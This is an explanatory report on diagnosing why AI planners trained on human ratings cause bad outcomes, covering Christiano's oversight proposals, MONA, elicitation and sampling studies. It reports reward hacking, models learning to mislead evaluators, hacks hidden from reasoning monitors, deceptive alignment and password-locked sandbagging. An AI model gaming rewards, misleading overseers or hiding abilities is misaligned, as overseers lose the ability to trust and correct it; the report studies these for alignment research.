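# Evaluation failure and capability failure in AI planners: how to tell them apart

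## How a planner is trained on human judgement, and three ways it can fail

An AI planner proposes plans or actions and learns from ratings of them, usually given by people. Many plans are too long or too technical for a person to check unaided, so the raters may use a second AI system that answers their questions about what a plan would do. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, study this arrangement as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Such a planner can look aligned and win approval for its plans but still cause bad results, for more than one possible reason.

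Suppose a planner at a software company proposes a change to the servers that route customers' connections. Two engineers read the code, ask an AI assistant how the new code would behave under normal traffic, run the tests and approve the change. It causes no problems for three months. Then, on a busy afternoon when some servers are down for maintenance, the changed servers lock up and customers lose their email for a day.

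Something similar happened without an AI planner in November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces a large outage on November 12 to a latent defect in the gateway servers of its email service. The defect caused the outage when planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from another product and the North American peak coincided, a combination the servers should have handled. Woodruff recounts in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) that the defect had arrived with a fix in July, so undoing the latest change did not help. The outage affected 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with it. A bad result after a careful review therefore need not be due to anything specific to AI.

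But when a planner proposed the change, we also need to find out whether its network contained information about the lock-up that never reached the engineers, or was unable to predict how the change would behave under that mix of conditions. In the second case, no question from the engineers would have helped.

### The training loop

In a written debate in December 2022, Paul Christiano offered a way to separate such cases. Christiano, an early developer of methods for training AI on human feedback, was then at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. He was debating the prospects for alignment with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, and he used a deliberately simple story to explain how AI systems might help people supervise other AI systems.

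A planner makes far more decisions than anyone can check, so the developers draw a random sample of them. People rate the sampled decisions with the help of AI assistants, and each rating becomes a single number called a reward. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of the planner's neural network a little at a time, making highly rated kinds of decision more likely.

The story depends on a demanding condition. If the planner has enough information to recognise that people would, on reflection, dislike an action, that action must predictably get a low reward. If that holds, the reward ranks actions by how good they are, as far as the planner can tell, and training favours a planner that aims at good actions. Christiano named two main ways the story could fail. The ratings may not be good enough, or training may produce a "deceptively aligned" model, which earns high rewards only to further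 some long-term goal of its own and pursues that goal once it meets situations unlike its training.

The AI assistant needs training as well. In the simplest version, it is a second output on the planner's own network. This report calls it the supervisor model, and uses "overseer" for the human evaluator together with whatever AI help the human has. The supervisor model trains on the same episodes as the planner, but it answers questions about the effects of plans. In Christiano's example, the question is what would happen to the temperature in a room if someone turned on a machine, and the answer is a 30% chance that it falls and a 70% chance that it stays the same. The human probes the answer, compares it with other possible answers, and scores its accuracy. Those scores train the supervisor model, just as the scores for plans train the planner.

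Because the planner and the part that answers questions share a network, training shapes the same internals for both jobs. This differs from attaching a language model to a finished planner to describe it. At least in principle, the part that answers questions can access whatever the planner learns about the world.

Christiano wanted the supervisor model's answers to be at least as correct as the beliefs implicit in the planner's behaviour. He argued that training might achieve this because gradient descent could train the model to report those beliefs, and would settle on another way of answering only if it scored better. He thought neither output could reliably predict which plans would earn a high reward, since that is a complicated empirical matter.

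A human judges the answers, so an answer that people find more convincing than the truth will also score better, and in those cases the argument gives no protection. Christiano told Alfour that his own work concentrated on this gap, where the planner implicitly understands some consequence of a plan but the supervisor model does not use that understanding when it answers.

### Rating a plan before or after its results

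The overseer can rate an action before seeing its result (process-based feedback) or wait until afterwards, when the rating can depend on the result (outcome-based feedback). Christiano usually has process-based feedback in mind. If the planner proposes using a calculator, for example, the overseer first judges whether that looks like a good idea, and the planner and the supervisor model see the output only after that.

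Waiting to collect a rating is not always safer. In the software case, it would have made things worse for quite a while, because the engineers would probably have given a higher rating after a month of running without visible problems than they did on the first day. Outcome-based feedback would have caught the defect only after the outage.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, drew the distinction slightly differently. They defined process-based feedback as supervision of each reasoning step, and outcome-based feedback as supervision of only the final result. They trained language models on grade-school arithmetic problems. A model that learned by imitating human-written solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and a model that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% wrong. But among problems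 with a correct final answer, the outcome-trained model's working contained at least one mistake 19.8% of the time, against 11.4% for the imitation-trained model. One solution, for example, reached the right number of face masks after stating that there are two days in a day. The gap between the models is approximate because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

Arithmetic suits outcome-based feedback because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues note that in other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction could raise its score by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Their rule of thumb is to use outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and to rate the process otherwise, and few important plans have such a measure.

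### Approval-directed agents

The idea of rewarding actions for how they look in advance goes back to Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. He proposed an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Such an agent has no goal of its own in the world. Christiano hoped that if the overseer rated carelessly, the agent would behave in a lacklustre way rather than pursue the wrong thing with determination.

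An approval-directed agent acts only on what looks good to both it and its overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how good its decisions can be. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, whether or not they are. To raise this limit, Christiano proposed giving the overseer more time and AI assistants.

The overseer's rating scale can also lead an agent to take bad risks. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent drives across, because crossing is probably the best action and the small chance of collapse barely lowers its expected rating. The overseer can correct this by marking down risky behaviour even when it would turn out to be safe, or by making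 the penalty for a collapse far larger than the penalty for undue caution. Ratings of software changes raise the same problem, since a change that is fine 99 times in 100 can look like an easy approval.

A later essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, turned the rule into a procedure that someone could program. One learner proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system takes it. In the other 1% of cases, a second learner decides whether to challenge the proposal. A challenge brings in a human operator, who may call on further AI assistants of the same kind. The operator gives the proposer a score of plus or minus one for whether the action seems good, and gives the challenger the same for whether the challenge was appropriate. The learners choose their outputs as if they will always be scored, so a small amount of human attention can govern many actions.

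Christiano's scheme depends on three hopes. *Explicability* means that an AI system can explain why it wants to do something nearly as well as it can choose what to do. The precise version is more demanding, because the system must learn to behave well from feedback on its explanations alone. Christiano noted that it is much easier to build a drone that learns to fly from its performance in the air than a system that can explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. *Efficacy* means that an operator with AI assistants can judge proposals as if she were as smart as the assistants, and can learn to do so with no outside signal to correct her. *Soundness* means that the planner cannot learn to undermine the evaluation, for example by finding useless actions that withstand criticism. The operator can discover such weaknesses by running the evaluation and seeing which actions pass,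 but that works only for mistakes the world can recover from.

With direct feedback on performance, explicability and efficacy become trivial, because the operator can let the system do the task and look at the result. The hopes matter only where people cannot tell whether the system has succeeded, where results take very long to appear, or where trying the plan would be dangerous. The software change belongs in the second group.

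Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put a version of this idea to an experimental test. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to pick the action with the highest sum of its immediate reward and the rewards it can expect later. MONA drops the later rewards and puts an approval score in their place. In state *s* the system picks the action *a* that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

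where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The estimate must not draw on what actually happened next.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for tests that were valid and correct, but not for thoroughness. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high rating in a way that the people who set the task did not want. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward from the same ratings but did better on high-quality tests that were not used in training. Those tests are an example of a reference value, the best available measure of how good a piece of work is, which is known to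 the experimenter but hidden from the overseer. The effect may differ in size in other settings, because Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model at the outset to behave as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn.

When approval depended on outcomes, the hacking returned. In a task about loan applications, approval was based on the decision a frozen model made after reading the trained model's summary. The trained model was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, but it learned to encode it in the summary's tone. This is decent evidence for Christiano's preference for rating in advance. However, while MONA removes the incentive to set up a hack over several steps, it cannot help when the overseer misjudges a single step, and a large plan submitted for approval all at once is a single step.

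### The three questions

The questions came up near the end of the exchange with Alfour, during a disagreement about planners that build successor systems. Christiano observed that people would be rating the planner's decisions by their expected consequences, including the consequences for alignment, so if the planner made a bad decision, something must have gone wrong with either the rating, the ability to judge or the planner's proposals. He was thinking of effects on alignment, but the questions apply to any effect that should change a rating.

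He asked whether "our evaluations fail to capture those effects". In this report, an evaluation failure is a rating that leaves out effects of the plan that would have changed the rating. One cause is unreported knowledge, where the model uses or represents information about a plan's effects but does not pass it on to the overseer. Evaluation failures can also have more ordinary causes, such as the human misreading a full answer from the supervisor model, reviewers running out of time, or nobody asking about maintenance days.

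Alfour next asked about "a differential capabilities problem where RL-AI is unable to make those evaluations" (RL-AI is his name for the planner). A capability failure here means that the model cannot work out the effects on which a correct evaluation depends, however anyone asks. The worrying case is a model that can design the server change but cannot work out what the change does under load, because a model that is bad at everything proposes little that could do harm. Christiano was sceptical that such gaps would arise by default. He pressed Alfour for a mechanism that would extend a planner's abilities, say from plans over days to plans over years, without also extending the supervisor model's. Alfour replied that a planner might be poorly calibrated about risk and the long term unless someone trained it for that. Christiano answered that developers would do so, since such judgement is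 part of the work they want done.

Last, Christiano asked whether alignment had failed so badly that the planner "doesn't even produce actions that we judge to be good". In this proposal failure, the planner does not come up with plans that the overseer rates well, either because it can't or because training did not instil the disposition to do so. The failure should show up early as low ratings, rather than three months later as an outage, which is why he added that it would mean "more immediate problems". In the software case, the engineers' approval is evidence against a proposal failure, but only to the extent that their ratings can be trusted.

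### Why the diagnosis matters

Each failure calls for different work. An evaluation failure calls for better oversight, which means more time for reviewers, sharper questions, and supervisor models rewarded for revealing flaws. None of that helps if the model cannot work out how the servers behave under load, because it has no answer to reveal. The developers would then have to improve its ability to evaluate, by training it to forecast the effects of changes or by giving it a simulator that can run maintenance and peak traffic together. If the planner proposes no good plans, stricter reviewers will only reject more of what it proposes. The planner needs different training or better elicitation, which means prompting, sampling or fine-tuning meant to bring out the best performance a model is capable of.

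A wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. If the ratings miss a flaw and developers respond with more training on the same ratings, they reward the planner for whatever wins approval, including behaviour that hides the flaw. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training language models on people's preferences. The training made models more convincing without making them better at the intended task. The rate at which human evaluators misjudged the models' answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on a programming task. Models trained on a better reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, which points to flaws in the ratings, more than training itself, as the cause.

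A remedy aimed at the visible symptom can backfire in a similar way. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Language about hacking the task fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who relied on the reasoning alone would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure itself is the likely cause.

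## Why a bad result does not show which failure caused it

After the outage, the software company's only records are a proposal, a reassuring forecast for normal traffic, passing tests and two approvals. Any of the three failures could have produced these same records.

The engineers heard nothing about the lock-up, and the record looks the same whether or not the network predicted it. Even a proposal failure could explain the record. Suppose the engineers disliked all five of the planner's proposals, but had to fix an older fault that day and so approved the least bad one. Written scores would have shown the low marks, but a log that contains only the word "approved" does not.

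Studying the outage more closely would show the company what was wrong with the code, but not why the planner proposed it or why it passed review.

### What a success score leaves out

Benchmarks have the same weakness, because a success rate adds up many such records without sorting them by cause of failure. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots. Only 5 directly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and only 3 assess whether it can verify the outcome. A planner needs these abilities to judge its own plans, but the other benchmarks measure them only as part of overall success.

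A single failed task is even weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis" because it can result from random variation in the model's output, an ambiguous question or a fault in the program that reads the answers.

Repeating the task removes some of this noise. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks. When an agent succeeded only sometimes, its failures tended to come from drifting away from a sequence of tool calls that usually works. When it failed every time, it took a wrong route fairly consistently, which the paper treats as a sign of missing capability. That is probably right for most of the tasks, but an agent that could do the task and consistently preferred a different result would produce the same pattern.

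Transcripts also help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts still contain information about capability when scores no longer distinguish between models. In some domains, that information was in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in the messages they wrote, so an overseer who sees mainly messages could miss it.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

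More and better records of behaviour can narrow the possible causes, but behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were considering AI systems that try to learn human values by watching people, who make mistakes, but the proof applies to any agent.

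It uses three objects. A policy, π, is a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation. A reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. A planning algorithm, p, takes a reward function and produces a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the agent's behaviour if

p(R) = π.

The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planning algorithm p produces π when given R. To prove this, let p be the algorithm that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So observing the agent does not rule out any reward function.

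Imagine a planner that always proposes a quick fix when it could have proposed a careful one. Three pairs explain this equally well.

| Explanation | Reward for quick fix | Reward for careful fix | How it chooses | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Quick fix |
| Perverse planner with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Quick fix |
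| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Proposes the quick fix regardless | Quick fix |

The perfect planner competently pursues the wrong goal, while the perverse planner has the right goal but fails at it every time, so its only fault is incompetence. The indifferent planner's behavior is something more like a habit.

Watching the planner handle another thousand requests would not show which failure caused the bad result. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Observing an agent in enough different environments resolves some other ambiguities about its goals, but not this one.

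Guessing the true reward function can lead to a large loss. A result based on earlier work on corrupted rewards shows that whatever an observer does without knowing the true reward function, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the maximum possible.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Because the perverse planner looks contrived, the obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

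Running p on R produces the policy, so any pair that explains a policy is also a program for it and can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The odd pairs come very close to this limit. The indifferent planner is just the program for the policy, with a reward of zero attached. The perfect planner needs only a few lines that pick the action with the highest reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy would do and 0 to everything else. Both pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available, though they give no insight into the agent.

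For any sensible pair (p, R), putting a minus sign in front of both parts gives a pair with a perverse planner that explains the same behaviour, because the two signs cancel. The new pair is about as simple as the old one but has exactly the opposite goal. Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes little difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the odd ones. It has to specify which of the agent's departures from ideal behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most of us would call that a mistake, but we would not call it a mistake to pay more for better chocolate. A full record of purchases would include both behaviours but would not identify which one was a mistake.

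This part of the argument is less secure. One objection is that a sensible explanation can contain extra information and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions might be the shortest way to generate its history. I don't see an answer to this objection in the theorem.

 The objection does not touch the cancelling minus signs, though, and those are enough to stop simplicity from telling a goal from its opposite.

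To pick out the sensible explanation, we have to assume which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and no amount of observation implies them. People share many of them, which is why we agree that someone running after a departing train wanted to catch it. An engineer who concludes that the planner "meant to write a working change and made a mistake" relies on the same kind of assumption.

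### What experimenters have besides behaviour

Besides observing an AI system, its developers can write new prompts, change the inputs, fine-tune the model and look at how it was trained. These options get around the theorem to different degrees.

Trying new prompts does not get around the theorem, which already assumes that the observer knows the planner's output for every input. *Learning human preferences*, a post on kinds of access to an agent, calls this "black-box" knowledge. In practice nobody knows every output, so new prompts are still very useful. If the planner proposes a sound change as soon as someone mentions the maintenance schedule, it is hard to argue that the planner was incapable of producing one.

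Fine-tuning and training records can provide evidence that a model's observed behavior does not. Two models that behave identically may respond differently to the same further training. If the records show that quick fixes earned the best ratings for months, the perfect planner with the wrong goal becomes much more likely than the perverse one, because gradient descent is unlikely to produce a system that works out the best action and then does the opposite. This is still an assumption about how training works, but researchers can test it.

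Looking inside the model can reveal more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but the first program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, provided that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one. A neural network has no such labels, so researchers have to establish what its parts represent.

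This is consistent with the theorem, because it supplies the extra assumptions that the theorem shows to be necessary, in a form that experiments can check. Much of the diagnosis also doesn't require separating goals from competence. It concerns whether the planner's outputs ever include a sound change, and whether the engineers would have rejected the faulty one if someone had shown them the lock-up. The theorem matters most when a model did badly and we want to know whether it was unable to do better or disposed not to.

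### The Codex test

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI turned that last question into an experiment. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code. They called a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and if two conditions hold:

1. The model is capable of outputting A.
2. The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

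A model that fails because it lacks the ability is merely incompetent.

Researchers can show that a model is capable of a task by getting it to do the task through prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or editing the network directly. They can also find a harder task that the model can do and that requires the first one. Any one of these results is enough to establish the ability, but failing to get any of them may only mean that nobody has found the right method. This makes it much easier to rule out a capability failure than to prove one.

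The experiment used 158 short Python problems, each with a description and a set of tests. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count off by one or a single wrong character. They gave Codex each problem after three solved examples drawn from those 30, either all correct or all subtly buggy. They also gave it the problems with no examples. Some prompts included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

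Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after correct ones, so it met the first condition. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap, which grew with the size of the model. Whether Codex met the second condition rests on a reasonable guess by Chen and colleagues that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples had simply confused the model, but thought this unlikely to matter much because its training data contained plenty of poor code with the same kind of bugs.

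Codex was trained mainly to continue text, and bad code is a natural continuation of bad code. Today's agents have had much more training since that stage, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. Newer studies suggest that the gap between ability and behaviour remains but does not always grow with capability. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line and encountered both useful cues and distracting instructions. Many of the agents followed both. GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability of the models tested but comparatively low alignment with the task, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment was much closer to its capability.

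*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports evidence closer to the second condition. It audited 100 failed episodes from twelve models. In 21 of them, the agent ran a check that displayed the violated requirement but made no edit in response in any of its four submissions. Another 24 episodes ended in a breakdown, such as malformed tool calls or an exhausted budget. Small open models often broke down before any question of alignment could arise. The failure rate therefore included both agents that had been shown the violated requirement and agents that could barely attempt the task.

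A warning in a transcript shows only that the information was available, so it does not establish that the agents in the 21 episodes knew better. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which sorted more than 3,600 agent failures into categories, does say that agents knew better when they submitted work despite explicit evidence that it was wrong. But a language model assigned those categories, and although its labels were closely consistent from run to run, that does not show they were accurate.

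### Where the Codex test stops

The first Codex condition, that the model can output A, corresponds to proposing. A model that cannot output A fails to propose it because it lacks the ability. If the model can output A and can tell that the user wants it, but still outputs B, the fault is probably in the disposition it acquired in training.

The second condition corresponds only loosely to evaluating. In the opening case, suppose the planner can write a sound change when prompted well and can tell that the engineers want servers that stay up. It then seems to meet both conditions, so the test would classify it as misaligned. Yet it may have been unable to work out that the change it proposed would lock up. Recognising what people want is different from recognising whether a plan will deliver it. To detect a capability failure, the second condition has to concern particular plans, so that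 the model must be able to tell that the engineers would reject this change.

The test also takes the user's preference as given. In the experiment, a set of tests decided which code was correct, without human judgment. A planner trained on ratings depends on that judgment, and it may propose the faulty change because reviewers rated such changes above sound ones. The Codex test might correctly show that the planner could have done better, but it would not reveal that the reviewers' ratings had trained it not to.

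### What it means to be capable

Philosophers have long explained the ability to do something as meaning that you would succeed if you tried. In a version of this account for AI models, a model is capable of a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

Reliability matters because even an unreliable system can succeed once. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems in its main benchmark with one attempt each. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. The attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability passed on only 44.5%. The right measure of what the model can do depends on whether someone will be there to pick out the good attempts.

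The word "try" need not imply that the model has intentions. One test is whether the output changes when relevant parts of the question change, but not when only irrelevant parts change. The engineers at the software company could ask the supervisor model about the faulty change again with different figures for traffic and the number of servers under maintenance. They could also reword the question and keep those figures the same.

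If the forecasts change with the figures and correctly predict the lock-up, the model was capable of the evaluation, and the engineers should look for an evaluation failure. If they change with the figures but are wrong, a capability failure becomes more likely. If the model gives the same reassuring answer whatever the figures, it has not attempted the forecast, and the engineers have learned little about whether it can make one.

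A network might use a prediction when it writes plans even though no prompt or fine-tuning gets it to state that prediction. Under the definitions used here, this is unreported knowledge and so an evaluation failure, but it looks just like inability from the outside. A variant of the perverse planner could also work out the right forecast and deliberately give a plausible wrong one. Its answers would still change with all the relevant figures, so it would look like a model that tried and failed.

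### Judging a plan by how it turned out

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. If every harmful result counts as unintended, and everything unintended counts as misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and no evidence could count against that explanation. He compares judging by results to hindsight in negligence law, where courts are supposed to judge an action by what was knowable at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did severe harm to society, judging by results would make the invention misaligned decades later.

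He proposes fixing the target in advance, which helps with the opening case. If the company's requirements already said that the servers must survive maintenance at peak hours, the change failed a standard that existed before the outage. If the engineers asked only about normal traffic and wrote down nothing else, they should be wary of deciding afterwards what they had meant. Here, though, hardly anyone would doubt that the company wanted its email to work at peak hours.

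Großmann's argument is easy to overstate. A bad result does not identify its cause, but it is still some evidence, and a run of similar outages after similar approvals would be much stronger evidence. The comparison with negligence also becomes ambiguous when an AI system takes part in the review, because "knowable at the time" can refer to what the engineers could foresee or to what the planner's network contained. The network may have contained a prediction of the lock-up even if the engineers had no way to foresee it and a fair court would clear them.

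## When the planner does not propose good plans

Suppose the engineers ask the planner for five server changes and all five are bad. The model may be unable to write good changes, or it may be able to but rarely do so, because training favoured something else or the request lacked a detail that would have led to a better answer. If the model can write good changes, a better prompt or a little more training may be enough. If it can't, the company needs a much more heavily trained model or a different one.

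A prompt that reliably brings out good plans shows that the model can write them, as long as the prompt doesn't itself supply the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating French words. The prompt can fairly ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not include a French-English dictionary. For the server planner, the prompt could fairly mention the maintenance schedule, but not include the finished code.

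### How well current models generate plans

When a language model doesn't propose good plans, we can no longer safely assume that it is unable to. That was the obvious first guess a few years ago, because language models failed even simple planning puzzles. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models without tools on 360 new tasks in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A validation program checked every plan, so a persuasive but broken plan received no credit.

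Each task also had a version in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names. This doesn't change the logic, so it makes no difference to a search program such as Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
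| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, but results varied a lot by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, where an older search program solved 34. Any valid plan counted, however long. Search programs still have a clear advantage at finding the shortest plan, and they run on a single processor core at a tiny fraction of the cost.

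GPT-5 solved at least 53 tasks with ordinary names that it failed when the names were random. Someone who saw only the failures might have wrongly concluded that it could not produce plans for those tasks.

Most requests to a planner are less tidy than competition puzzles. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 cases in 22 domains. Another language model judged the answers, so the scores are less reliable than formally checked ones. When the models had to write a whole plan in advance, GPT-5 got 74.5% right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.1% and the older GPT-4o 19.5%. When they saw the results of earlier steps and chose only the next one, the same three models scored 77.4%, 77.3% and 57.6%. GPT-4o evidently could choose a reasonable next step in many cases, but often could not put together a whole plan.

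The judge also labelled what was wrong with each plan. Of GPT-5's whole plans, 16.4% violated a constraint and 6.3% contained a logical error such as a missing prerequisite, but only 0.3% showed a misunderstanding of the goal. These labels narrow down the cause but don't establish it, since a model may violate a constraint because it can't satisfy it or because it lost track of it. Distraction clearly causes some failures. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to a set of whole-plan tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 77.3% to 55.4%.

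In some cases, no plan could work, and the right response was to refuse. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. A planner that always produces something can therefore fail at proposing even when it can generate many plans. Newer models have replaced most of the models in both studies, so the scores are better read as a lower bound on current performance.

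### Sampling many plans

The cheapest way to find out whether good plans are within reach is to ask many times. If each sample has probability *p* of being a good plan, and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one good plan in *N* samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each sample independently has a 2% chance of containing a sound change (p = 0.02), the chance that at least one does is 2% for one sample, about 18% for ten and about 87% for a hundred. So a planner that almost always fails on a single attempt may still produce a sound change in most sets of a hundred.

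Each task has its own value of *p*, and an average over tasks can be misleading. One planner might have a 2% chance of success on every task, while another always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 2% with one attempt per task. With a hundred attempts per task, the first solves about 87% of the tasks, while the second still solves 2%.

A run of failures is also limited evidence. If none of a hundred samples is good, *p* is probably below about 3%, because a model with a 3% chance of success per sample would fail all hundred times only about one time in twenty. But *p* could still be 1%, which is enough for a company that can afford a thousand samples.

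Best-of-N sampling tests what a model can propose only if the experimenter uses the reference value to pick the best plan. For server changes, that value might come from a full simulation of maintenance at peak traffic. If the engineers or the planner choose instead, a failure could mean either that none of the hundred plans was good or that the chooser missed a good one. For this reason, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* samples is correct.

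Finding a good plan among many samples shows that the planner can produce one, but not that it can recognise one. If each plan has a 2% chance of being good, a planner that generates a hundred and picks one at random still has only a 2% chance of submitting a good plan.

A planner can also succeed by luck, since enough random typing would eventually produce a working server change. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning on problems the models rarely solved. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the untrained model had reached the right answer to 25 of these hard questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning throughout. Flawed server changes can also pass a weak set of tests by accident, so the reference check has to be stricter than the planner's usual check.

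### Better prompts and tools

If sampling finds no good plans, the prompt or the tool interface may be at fault. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, with a simple system prompt and a more forgiving way to call tools. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, average success on one attempt rose from 5.6% to 15.6%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 15.2% to 49.1%. Much of the apparent inability had been trouble with the format. The same set-up made fully trained models do worse, so no single prompt is a fair test for every model.

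Sun and colleagues found that telling models which errors to look for had a large effect. One open model, InternVL3.5-241B, got 22% of a sample of whole-plan tasks right. Its score rose to 28.7% when it revised its own plans without guidance, and to 51.3% when it revised them using a list of common planning errors. The list contained no solutions, so the model must already have been largely able to produce the better plans. With a separate critic using the same list, the score was 60%, though some of that improvement came from the critic. On step-by-step decisions, however, self-revision with the list lowered the same model's score from 79.3% to 72%.

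When a model is tested with tools, it is harder to tell how much of the result reflects the model's own ability. *GenePlan* (2026) put GPT-4o inside an evolutionary search, which repeatedly generates candidates and keeps the better ones. The combination scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 means the best plan, against 0.93 for Fast Downward, an established planning program. That score measures GPT-4o and the search together, which is appropriate if the company will deploy both. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that leaves out such details "just a claim about a testing configuration".

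The configuration can matter more than the choice of model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a coding benchmark with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. Some obstacles have nothing to do with planning. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people step in when an agent gets stuck on a refusal, a CAPTCHA or broken infrastructure, if the aim is to measure the best the agent can do.

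### Fine-tuning on a few good plans

Some abilities don't appear under any prompt the testers think of. To look for them, testers can fine-tune the model on a handful of good plans and test it on new tasks. A large improvement suggests that the model already had the skill, because a handful of examples is too few to teach a hard skill from nothing. Testers can't draw that conclusion after training on thousands of examples, because the training itself may have taught the skill.

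To see how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained open models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The hidden abilities were writing code, solving competition maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining the faults in a piece of code. They then tried to restore these abilities without the password.

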